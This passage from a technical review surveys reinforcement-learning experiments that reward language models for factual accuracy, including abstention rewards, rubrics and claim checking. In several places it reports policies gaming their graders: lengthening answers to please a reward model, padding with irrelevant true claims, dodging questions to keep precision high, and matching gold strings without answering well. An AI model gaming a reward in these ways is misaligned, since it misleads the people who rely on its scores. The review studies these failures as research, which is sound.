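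Other ways of using the same gold answers mostly did worse than GRPO. On Natural Questions, fine-tuning the policy on the gold answers changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +2.6 points, and DPO added less than two points. Repeatedly fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers added between 2.5 and 6.6 points. PopQA is an exception that the paper's summary does not mention. Fine-tuning on the gold answers brought Qwen2.5-7B to 22.1% on PopQA, compared with 22.3% for GRPO, and came within two points of GRPO on the other two models. This may be because PopQA builds its questions from a few templates, so training on some questions helps with the rest.

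### Retrieval, with some help from wording

To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from the starting model. They then looked at the questions it got wrong under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. On Natural Questions, the trained policy answered about 52% of these questions correctly when 9 to 16 of the 128 samples were right, and about 84% when at least 65 were right. When no samples were right, it still answered 6% to 13% correctly, depending on the model.

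The results for that last group suggest that training on some facts can occasionally bring out others that the policy almost never produces, which the mathematics didn't settle. Zero successes in 128 samples doesn't mean the model lacks the fact, since a true success rate of 0.5% would give that result about half the time.

A second test supports the same conclusion. After training, one or two samples per question were enough to get as many right answers as 16 or 32 samples had before. With 256 samples, the gap between the starting model and the trained policy narrowed substantially. The starting model could already produce most of the facts if sampled enough times, and training made them more likely to appear in the first few samples. *DeepSeekMath* found much the same for mathematics.

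Yang and colleagues trained separate policies on equal numbers of questions that the starting model got right often, sometimes or never in 128 attempts. The "never" questions made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain, compared with 70% for the "sometimes" questions and 31% for the "often" questions. This is the most surprising result, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. They explain that right answers did turn up occasionally during training and that GRPO then reinforced them. Each question got 40 attempts over eight passes, so a correct answer with a 1% chance per attempt had about a one in three chance of appearing at least once.

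Their explanation for the failure on SimpleQA, that starting accuracy was too close to zero, is harder to reconcile with this. The "never" questions had an even lower success rate, and there were roughly as many of them. The difference is more likely in what the models had stored. A 7-billion-parameter model may hold many facts from Natural Questions that it rarely produces, but lack most of those in SimpleQA.

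Some of the measured gain may come from how the answers were worded. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The annotators accepted 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones, a rise of 8, while the judge accepted 45 and 59, a rise of 14. The judge rejected 11 of the 56 right answers from before training but only 5 of the 64 from after, probably because the later answers were more clear-cut. The samples are too small to show how much of the gain this explains. The judge accepted none of the 80 answers that the annotators rejected, which offers some reassurance about reward hacking.

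The filter removes overlap between the GRPO questions and the test, but the web text used in the first stage of training could still have included the test questions and their answers, since TriviaQA dates from 2017 and Natural Questions from 2019. If so, part of what GRPO brought out would be memorised test material, and gains might be smaller on facts that appear only in ordinary text.

### Exact-match rules against a trained reward model

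When Yang and colleagues replaced the judge with an exact-match rule on Natural Questions, the gains shrank from 13–16 points to 1–4. The rule gave zero to correct answers worded differently from the gold answer, so the policy had far fewer rewarded answers to learn from.

Su and colleagues made a similar comparison on free-form school mathematics and college exam questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from a rule that checked whether the gold answer appeared in the response, a 72-billion-parameter judge, or a 7-billion-parameter reward model they had trained to imitate the judge's verdicts. They used three algorithms related to GRPO, including RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. With RLOO and 30,000 training questions, accuracy on the college questions rose from 15.0% to 26.3% with the rule, 28.1% with the reward model and 28.4% with the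 large judge.

The differences grew with more training data. This table shows accuracy with RLOO and right-or-wrong rewards.

| Training questions | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, reward model | College, rule | College, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 40,000 | 62.1% | 64.1% | 24.0% | 32.4% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 80,000 | 61.4% | 64.8% | 18.0% | 34.6% |
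| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

On the college questions, each increase in training data made the policy trained with the rule-based reward worse, until it had lost nearly everything it had gained. In the applied sciences, which include medicine, it ended at 13.4%, compared with 32.7% under the reward model. Su and colleagues do not establish why, but longer training may give the policy more time to drift towards responses that contain the right string without answering well.

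The size of the gap is uncertain, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored all the final policies and had also labelled the reward model's training data. A policy that learned to exploit a weakness the reward model shared with Qwen would score higher than it should. Qwen also read only the last line of each response. People would have to check the final answers to find out how much this matters.

These runs are also weaker evidence about recall than Yang and colleagues' runs. Su and colleagues drew test and training questions at random from the same pool and describe no filter for repeated facts. Training the policy to imitate only the gold answers brought it to 23.1% on the college questions, most of the way to its score with the rule. On mathematics, where the steps matter more, imitation raised the score only from 43.4% to 45.7%.

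Soft scores use the reward model's estimated probability of a match. They raised college accuracy from 27.3% to 31.2% with REINFORCE, the simplest of the three training methods, but made no difference with REINFORCE++.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

Yang and colleagues used a prompt that asked for an entity and did not invite abstention, and they reported only accuracy. If a policy starts guessing at questions it used to decline, its accuracy rises even if it has learned nothing. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. They trained two models on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, again without written reasoning, and tested them on held-out questions.

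| Reward used in training | Llama-3.1-8B: right | Abstained | Wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (told to abstain if unsure) | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Right 1, all else 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Right 1, abstain 0, wrong −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

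The first two rows show that right-or-wrong training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 23.0% to 37.0%. Its wrong answers also rose, from 44.5% to 63.0%, because it stopped abstaining altogether. Most of the accuracy gain came from answering more questions: when the model answered, it was right 34% of the time before training and 37% afterwards. If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about three quarters of the reward for a right one, the training made this model worse.

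The gain was real for Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely abstained before training. The same reward raised its accuracy by 17.6 points and cut its wrong answers by 11.6 points. Both models lost the ability to say "I don't know", as expected from the guessing threshold when a reward scores abstentions and errors the same.

Penalising wrong answers fixes this but can make the model abstain too often. In the third row, Qwen2.5-7B declines 83% of the questions and gets only 11.9% right, about half its original accuracy. Gao and colleagues traced the problem to the groups sampled early in GRPO training. Most of the groups that affect abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in such groups the abstentions always get a positive advantage. The policy therefore learns to abstain before it has had much chance to find right answers. In the runs with the smallest batches, Llama-3.1-8B quickly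 began abstaining on every question. All its responses then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

### Rewarding abstention at the edge of the policy's knowledge

KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other answers in the group. If at least one of the eight answers is right, it treats the question as one the policy can answer, so right answers earn 1 and both abstentions and errors earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. Questions can therefore change from unknown to known as the policy improves, and nobody has to label them as known or unknown in advance.

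Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which encourages the policy to look for answers. In the second, all of them use the new reward, which trains the policy to abstain on questions it keeps getting wrong. After the first stage alone, Llama-3.1-8B got 50.6% right and 31.4% wrong, so the second stage reduced wrong answers by nearly 15 points but also reduced right answers by about 8. Gao and colleagues also tried using only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage. The policy stopped abstaining and did not start again in the second stage, because GRPO can reinforce "I don't know" only if the policy sometimes writes it.

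Compared with the untrained models, KARL cut wrong answers by 38.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 20.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, while raising accuracy by 4.0 and 3.3. Wrong answers also fell on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, although the training data came only from Natural Questions. On BioASQ, Llama-3.1-8B's share of wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, and its accuracy rose from 55.8% to 57.7%.

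Whether KARL beats the simple penalty depends on the weight given to wrong answers. KARL comes out ahead for both models on the combined reliability score that Gao and colleagues use. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses a fixed number of points, KARL does better only when that number is below 1.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and below about 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B. For medical advice, where errors can be very harmful, the simple penalty's more cautious policy might be preferable despite its lower accuracy.

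This happens because KARL counts a question as known if at least one of eight sampled answers is right, and then punishes abstaining as much as a mistake. A policy that answers a question correctly only 8% of the time has about an even chance of producing at least one right answer in eight. A flat penalty of 1 for mistakes would favour abstaining on any question the policy gets right less than 50% of the time. With groups of four answers, KARL is more likely to miss what the policy knows, and Llama-3.1-8B abstained more (56.8%) and got fewer right (32.2%).

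The abstention rate depends on how researchers measure it. Gao and colleagues first search each response for phrases such as "I don't know" and send only the remaining responses to a judge. In one of their examples, a policy trained with the simple penalty predicted that a chicken population would probably increase, then added that it didn't know the exact outcome. The software counted this response as an abstention even though it made a claim. Some of the fall in wrong answers could therefore come from hedged claims being counted as abstentions.

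### False statements in the reasoning

In the experiments on recall and abstention, the policy answered without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning gives the policy more opportunities to state something false, and a reward for the final answer doesn't penalize false statements made along the way. Li and Ng compared ordinary models with reasoning models on three tests. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, HalluQA tests for false statements in Chinese, and HaluEval requires the model to choose the correct answer from two options.

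The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The gap was 8 points on HalluQA and almost 19 on HaluEval. Several smaller reasoning models did far worse than their non-reasoning counterparts.

This is weaker evidence against outcome-only training than it looks, because the models are finished products that may differ in much more than the reward. All the smaller reasoning models except QwQ-32B had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, not through their own reinforcement learning. One of these imitators scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where random guessing would score about 50%, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o on all three tests.

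Li and Ng's proposed correction is more useful here because they compared it with plain GRPO on the same data. A checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with a Wikipedia passage and marks it as supported, contradicted or neither. These marks contribute to the reward for the whole response, and they can also reverse the sign of the advantage for individual sentences. If a response has an advantage of −0.9 because its final answer is wrong, a supported sentence in it gets +0.9 instead, so training reinforces that sentence. In a response with a positive advantage, a contradicted sentence gets a negative advantage.

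Qwen2.5-7B was trained with the corrected method on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions that require combining several facts. Its score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval. These gains include any that plain GRPO would also have produced. The direct comparison covered only HaluEval and one mathematics test, and the corrected method stayed ahead of plain GRPO on both. Using 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000 didn't improve the HaluEval score further. The method needs a relevant passage for every factual question, which a collection of short gold answers doesn't supply.

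### Rewarding the probability of the gold answer

Developers can also do without a grader. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, have the policy write its reasoning $z$ for question $x$ and then insert the gold answer $a$ in place of the policy's own. The reward is the probability that the policy gives to that answer:

$$R=\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)$$

If only one string of text counts as correct, this equals the average reward that an exact-match rule would give after the same reasoning. The method, called VeriFree, computes that average directly, so it removes the luck of which answer the policy happens to sample. Its basic update follows the average over sampled reasoning of

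$$R\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\big]$$

The first term makes reasoning more likely if it leads to the gold answer. The second term trains the policy to write the gold answer after that reasoning, so, unlike in GRPO, the text of the gold answer enters the update.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions with gold answers of fewer than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models using a variant of GRPO with Ma and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter grader. They tested the models on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two large multiple-choice exams covering many subjects.

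| Model size | MMLU-Pro: start | Trained grader | VeriFree | SuperGPQA: start | Trained grader | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% | 17.4% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% | 24.7% | 34.3% | 35.1% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% | 31.0% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

VeriFree roughly matched the trained grader without having to run one. Differences of about a point could easily reverse in another run, and the two methods also used different update rules, with a length penalty only in the grader version. The gains probably come more from reasoning than from recall. A policy trained without any mathematics questions still improved on mathematics tests, and a multiple-choice exam only requires the policy to recognise the right answer.

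Like exact match, VeriFree credits only the gold answer's wording, even when other wordings are correct. Suppose the gold answer is "adrenaline", and sound reasoning leads the policy to write "adrenaline" 30% of the time and "epinephrine" 60%. VeriFree gives that reasoning a score of 0.3. Worse reasoning that leads to "adrenaline" 40% of the time and to an antihistamine otherwise gets 0.4. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent forms of the gold answers to a mathematics training set, results improved slightly.

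VeriFree gives only a weak signal on obscure facts, because its push towards the gold answer shrinks with that answer's probability. The signal is steadier than GRPO's, since VeriFree gives some reward even when the policy would never sample the right answer. But in the one-parameter example used earlier to compare imitation with GRPO, a gold answer with a 0.1% probability would have a gradient of about 0.001, even smaller than GRPO's 0.004.

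Two older methods, JLB and LaTRO, push the policy towards the gold answer with full strength, regardless of the answer's probability. Zhou and colleagues object that this can teach a policy to write "6" after reasoning that arrives at 7. The objection is sound for arithmetic but weaker for a birthday, where there is no reasoning for the answer to contradict. Zhou and colleagues did not test closed-book recall, so it is unclear which approach would work better for such facts.

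## Training experiments on long answers

An answer of several paragraphs can make dozens of claims. It can fail by leaving facts out or by getting them wrong, and rewards differ in how they treat these two failures. Add a fifth answer to the anaphylaxis example:

- E. "Inject adrenaline into the muscle of the upper arm, and repeat after five minutes if there is no improvement."

Answer E names the wrong site, and answer B leaves out the second dose. The table shows the answers scored in three ways, with each stated fact counted as one claim.

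| Answer | Share of gold facts present (recall) | Share of claims that are true (precision) | 1 if every claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (all four facts) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B (no second dose) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1 |
| C (adrenaline only) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1 |
| E (wrong site) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

A rubric made of the gold facts measures recall, so it treats B's omission and E's error alike. Precision separates B from E, but it gives C full marks for a single fact. Measuring precision also requires a way to check claims that the gold answer doesn't contain. Researchers have given graders a gold answer or rubric, a source document, or evidence retrieved separately for each claim.

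### Rubrics drawn from gold answers

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions. Their most informative experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and another 1,000 for testing. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, and the test score depends on how well the policy's answers meet the rubric's criteria.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
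|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| GRPO, judge rates the answer unaided | 23.9% |
| GRPO, judge rates the answer against a gold answer | 31.7% |
| GRPO, model-written rubric, no gold answer | 32.0% |
| GRPO, model-written rubric based on the gold answer | 35.9% |
| GRPO, physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a gold answer added 7.8 points to the score, and replacing that answer with a rubric based on it added another 4.2. Fine-tuning on the expert answers scored lowest, although it was the only method that trained the policy directly on their text.

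A difference of about a point, such as the one between model-written and physician-written rubrics, could be chance, because what appears to be the same recipe as the 35.9% run scored 37.2% in another of the paper's comparisons. The paper also claims that even its weakest rubric method significantly beats rating against a gold answer, but that difference is only 0.3 points.

A better rubric writer can partly make up for a missing gold answer. When several models wrote rubrics without one, the policies trained on them scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, and GPT-4o's rubrics gave the best result. The benefit of rubrics also depends on the judge. In a separate test, training with rubrics beat training with unaided ratings by 4.7 points when Qwen-7B-Instruct was the judge, but by only 0.1 points when Qwen-14B-Instruct was.

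The team also removed parts of the rubrics. Keeping only the "Essential" criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls, the criteria most directly aimed at false or dangerous statements, left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a language model to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both during training and in the final evaluation, so a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes would score well in both. In the tests on fixed answers, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with a panel of stronger models on about 17% of medical criteria. HealthBench also covers communication and completeness, so the overall score can rise without the answers containing fewer false statements.

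GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, provides a more independent check because each question has a fixed correct option, which leaves little room for a judge's preferences. Policies trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher (relative) than those trained on unaided ratings, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. If the weaker policy scored between 30% and 40%, a 7% improvement would be two or three percentage points. The GPQA result also appears to come from policies trained on the science rubrics, so it doesn't confirm the medical gains.

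A multiple-choice score can overstate how well a model can answer without the options. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions. OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and Qwen3-235B from 69.3% to 55.6%. A policy that picks the right option on GPQA may likewise be unable to state the same fact in a long answer.

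In a later experiment, reported in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on the heart-related part of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics. Accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench examples rose from 36.2% to 50.2%, though some of the gain may come from the supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. An independent clinician rated 61% of responses clinically acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe. The paper's summary gives no such ratings for the original model, so they are better evidence of the finished system's quality than of the effect of training.

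### Ratings from a small trained grader

Li and colleagues trained PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter grader, on human ratings. It compares a response directly with a gold answer. They used it in GRPO on about 29,500 prompts, with four answers in each group, and trained the same policies with three other graders for comparison. ROUGE-L measures how much of the gold answer's wording appears in the response, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the two texts. GRM-LLaMA-3B, a preference-trained reward model, scores the response without a gold answer.

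The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4 and human raters both used a scale from 1 to 5.

| Grader used in training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM-LLaMA-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| None (fine-tuning on gold answers) | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

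GPT-4 rated the policies trained with PrefBERT and GRM-LLaMA-3B almost equally, but people rated the GRM-LLaMA-3B policy far lower. Its answers were filling the 1,024-token limit by the 60th training step, because GRM-LLaMA-3B gave longer answers higher scores. Training with PrefBERT didn't have this effect, possibly in part because PrefBERT compares each answer with a gold answer. But a gold answer alone isn't enough, since ROUGE-L and BERTScore used the same gold answers and produced little improvement.

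The human evidence is limited to ratings by four of the paper's authors, who judged answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. The published averages are also inconsistent, because PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets, which ranged from 3.5 to 3.6.

The ratings also don't isolate factual accuracy. The share of answers with structured formatting rose from 29% to 81% under PrefBERT, and raters often found such answers easier to read. The team examined 26 cases where people preferred the trained policy to the original, and found improvements in instruction following, tone and fluency. Some gold answers came from a Reddit forum, and the team acknowledges that many of these may be wrong.

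Aggarwal and colleagues tested a larger trained grader on tasks with and without gold answers. They trained the grader by reinforcement learning on known verdicts. It writes out its reasoning as it compares several of the policy's answers at once, and these comparisons provide the reward. The researchers report that this produced better policies than preference-trained reward models or rule-based checkers did. Training the grader on the policy's own answers also worked better than training it on other models' answers or prompting the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

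Their tasks were mathematics, physics and instruction-following, where a strong grader can often judge a response without a gold answer. The results therefore don't show that a grader can judge long factual answers without a gold answer or other evidence.

### A source passage that only the judge can read

A document usually contains more facts than a gold answer, so a judge with the document can check more of what the policy writes. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to write about 100,000 questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria, from a similar number of scientific and technical documents. During training, GPT-OSS-20B graded each answer using the rubric and the source passage. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question, so it had to answer from its parameters.

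The reward was again the weighted share of criteria met, but the judge could give partial credit on each one. Scoring criteria separately can reduce the effect of random grading errors. Suppose the errors on different criteria are independent, and each criterion's score, expressed as a share of its weight $w_j$, has error variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the total reward is then

$$\tau^2\,\frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}$$

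For the seven-criterion anaphylaxis rubric used earlier, this equals $\tau^2/6.4$. Errors that affect many criteria together, such as a tendency to believe confident technical prose, don't average out this way.

On held-out questions, the original model earned 26.1% of the available reward. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents raised this to 41.8%, and GRPO reached 71.7%. The trained 8-billion-parameter policy scored nearly as high as GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote the rubrics.

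This score probably overstates how much science the policy learned. The same judge graded the answers in training and testing, and no person checked its grades. The team also split the questions at random, so some test questions may come from the same documents as training questions. A policy can earn credit for precise terminology, stated limitations and step-by-step justification without learning many more facts.

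Results on outside benchmarks support this more modest reading. Accuracy rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on the main GPQA set and from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset where the gain amounts to 16 more correct answers. Both starting scores are about what random guessing would give, so part of the improvement could come from handling the test format better. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.9 and 2.8 points.

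Bhattarai and colleagues expected the training to transfer reasoning habits more than facts. They had instructed GPT-OSS-120B to write questions that test understanding instead of recall. They caution that the results come from a single training run.

### Checking each claim against retrieved evidence

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore in their grader instead of gold answers. VeriScore splits an answer into claims, searches Google for evidence about each one and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. The original software takes about two minutes per answer. The team cut this to under five seconds by running many steps in parallel, but the checking models occupied 32 GPUs.

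A reward based only on precision can encourage the policy to write less. If an answer makes $T$ claims and $F$ of them are supported, adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being supported raises the expected precision only when

$$p>\frac{F}{T}$$

An answer with one certain fact has a precision of 1, so adding any less certain fact lowers its expected score. The policy can also keep its precision high by changing the subject. In an early experiment, a policy answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney, saying that details of his work were not readily available, and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

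Chen and colleagues therefore combined precision with terms for detail and relevance:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[y\succ y_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

The second term grows with the number of supported claims, but each additional claim adds less because of the logarithm. The last term adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer $y$ to $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, an answer from a reference model. An answer in the wrong format receives −1.

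The team added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also rewards the policy for including more facts. It has the same effect as adding one false claim to every answer. Under $F/(T+1)$, answers C, B and A score 0.50, 0.75 and 0.80, so longer correct answers earn more. E scores 0.60, so leaving out the second dose lowers the score by 0.05, while naming the wrong site lowers it by 0.20. Adding a claim to answer C raises its expected score if the claim is more likely than not to be supported.

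The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at different weights, averaged over six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. "Win rate" is how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
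| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision reward did not make these answers less detailed. The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, while unsupported claims fell by more than half. The 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. However, the win rate of 43.5% suggests that the answers became less useful.

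Adding the detail term alone made this worse. Precision and the number of supported claims both rose, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the policy added general statements that were true but not very relevant. Such statements can dilute errors. If answer E added nine true but irrelevant claims, its precision would rise from 0.75 to 0.92 even though the injection site would still be wrong.

The relevance term corrected this but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The reward for the team's main model includes only precision and relevance. With relevance in the reward, adding a heavy weight on detail produces about 15 more supported claims per answer, but also about six more unsupported ones.

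DPO, trained on pairs chosen for their difference in precision, reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main GRPO model, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The comparison doesn't isolate the training algorithm, because the GRPO reward included relevance and the DPO pairs did not. GRPO with the precision reward alone had a win rate of 43.5%, so the relevance term accounts for more of the gap in win rate than the change of algorithm.

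Some of the improvement seems to involve better recall of facts. On requests for short biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, and the average number of supported claims rose from 10.3 to 14.8. Learning only to omit doubtful statements wouldn't have increased the number of supported claims. Chen and colleagues used different language models for the final claim checks and preference judgements than in training, which reduces the risk that the policy had learned to exploit one grader. However, they split and checked claims by the same method as in training, and no people verified the results.

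### Rewarding only answers without errors

A binary retrieval-augmented reward avoids the dilution problem. It gives 1 if the checker finds no errors in the answer and 0 otherwise, so adding safe statements to answer E would leave its reward at 0.

Long answers rarely pass when every claim must be correct. If each of $n$ claims is correct with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the whole answer is correct with probability $p^n$. At 95% accuracy per claim, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 21% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the 30-claim answer passes only 4% of the time, and about 71% of groups of eight answers would contain no rewarded answer. The binary reward can also favour short answers, because a weak policy would earn rewards mostly when it says little.

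Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compared the binary reward with a continuous VeriScore reward on four models. Their score combines precision, $P$, with the number of supported claims, $S$, measured against the number expected for the topic, $K$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right)$$

The table gives averages over five sets of questions. The last column shows Luo and colleagues' own method, which uses imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, have GPT-5 rewrite the answer to rely on the reliable steps, and train the model on the result.

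| Model | Before training | Continuous reward | Binary reward | Imitation with reliability labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 | 63.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 | 69.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 | 73.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 | 71.79 |

The two rewards performed almost equally on every model. Both raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than six points but did little for the Qwen models, especially the two smaller ones. These scores can hide a change in behaviour, since a gain in precision can cancel out a loss of detail. Luo and colleagues were testing the two rewards against their own method and may have tuned them less carefully. The results are still evidence that checking claims during reinforcement learning does not reliably improve a model that has already had extensive training.

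### Separate rewards for recall and precision

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (KLCF; Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a checklist of facts with a check on everything else the policy claims. To build the checklists, the researchers had the base model answer every question eight times, then used software to extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. They removed duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims and used the rest as the checklist.

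The checklist therefore works like a gold answer limited to facts that the model has already produced at least once. This limit suits GRPO, which can reinforce a fact only when the policy states it. It also rules out teaching new facts, which the team describes as deliberate.

During training, a grader marks each checklist fact as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. With $N_c$, $N_x$ and $N_m$ for the three counts, the rewards are

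$$R_{\text{recall}}=\frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x+N_m},\qquad R_{\text{precision}}=\frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x}$$

If the checklist contained the four anaphylaxis facts, B and E would both have a recall of 0.75. B would have a precision of 1 because it omits a fact without contradicting it, while E would have a precision of 0.75.

These rewards can't detect a false claim about something outside the checklist. For that, the team trained a truthfulness model on claims that the Wikipedia check had supported or refuted. It gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 without looking anything up, and the answer's truthfulness reward is the average:

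$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}s(c)$$

Here $C$ is the set of claims in the answer and $s(c)$ is the score of claim $c$. The final reward is a weighted sum of the three, with smaller terms for general quality, format and length. Because all the searches happen beforehand, grading took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a method that searches during training. Preparing the checklists and the truthfulness model took about 20 hours.

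The team varied the weights while training Qwen2.5-14B. FActScore measures the share of supported facts in biographies, and LongWiki contains questions based on Wikipedia articles. Recall on LongWiki depends on how many supported claims an answer contains, up to a target of 32, and not on the training checklist.

| Weight on recall | Weight on precision | Weight on truthfulness | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
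|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 55.7% | 0.695 | 0.490 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 69.5% | 0.434 | 0.679 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 |

With the checklist rewards alone, the policy included slightly more supported facts, but its overall precision did not improve. A rubric built only from gold facts would probably have the same weakness. With the truthfulness reward alone, precision rose to 0.724 while recall fell to 0.369. This reward is a plain average with no extra 1 in the denominator, so dropping any claim that scores below the average of the rest raises it.

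The loss of detail depended on the type of question. On LongFact, another set of questions requiring long answers, training with the truthfulness reward alone raised recall slightly, from 0.614 to 0.633. A judge still preferred the original model's answers 63% of the time.

The fourth row shows KLCF's chosen weights, which raised FActScore by 14.4 points and LongWiki precision by 0.117 while keeping recall slightly above its starting level. The 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions also improved on every factual measure. The team compared the weights on the same benchmarks it used for its final results, so the reported scores may be somewhat higher than those weights would achieve elsewhere.

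The team also tested a simpler reward, FActScore, on a model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. LongWiki precision rose from 0.532 to 0.647, but recall fell from 0.503 to 0.472. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised recall to 0.616 but lowered precision to 0.568. KLCF did better than this combination on both measures, with recall of 0.663 and precision of 0.597.

### What the final tests measured

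| Experiment | Main final test | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Physicians' rubrics, with the training judge | Rubric satisfaction, including accuracy |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | Physicians' rubrics and one clinician's ratings | Rubric satisfaction and clinical acceptability |
| Li and colleagues (PrefBERT) | Ratings by GPT-4 and people | General quality |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | Held-out rubrics, with the training judge | Rubric satisfaction |
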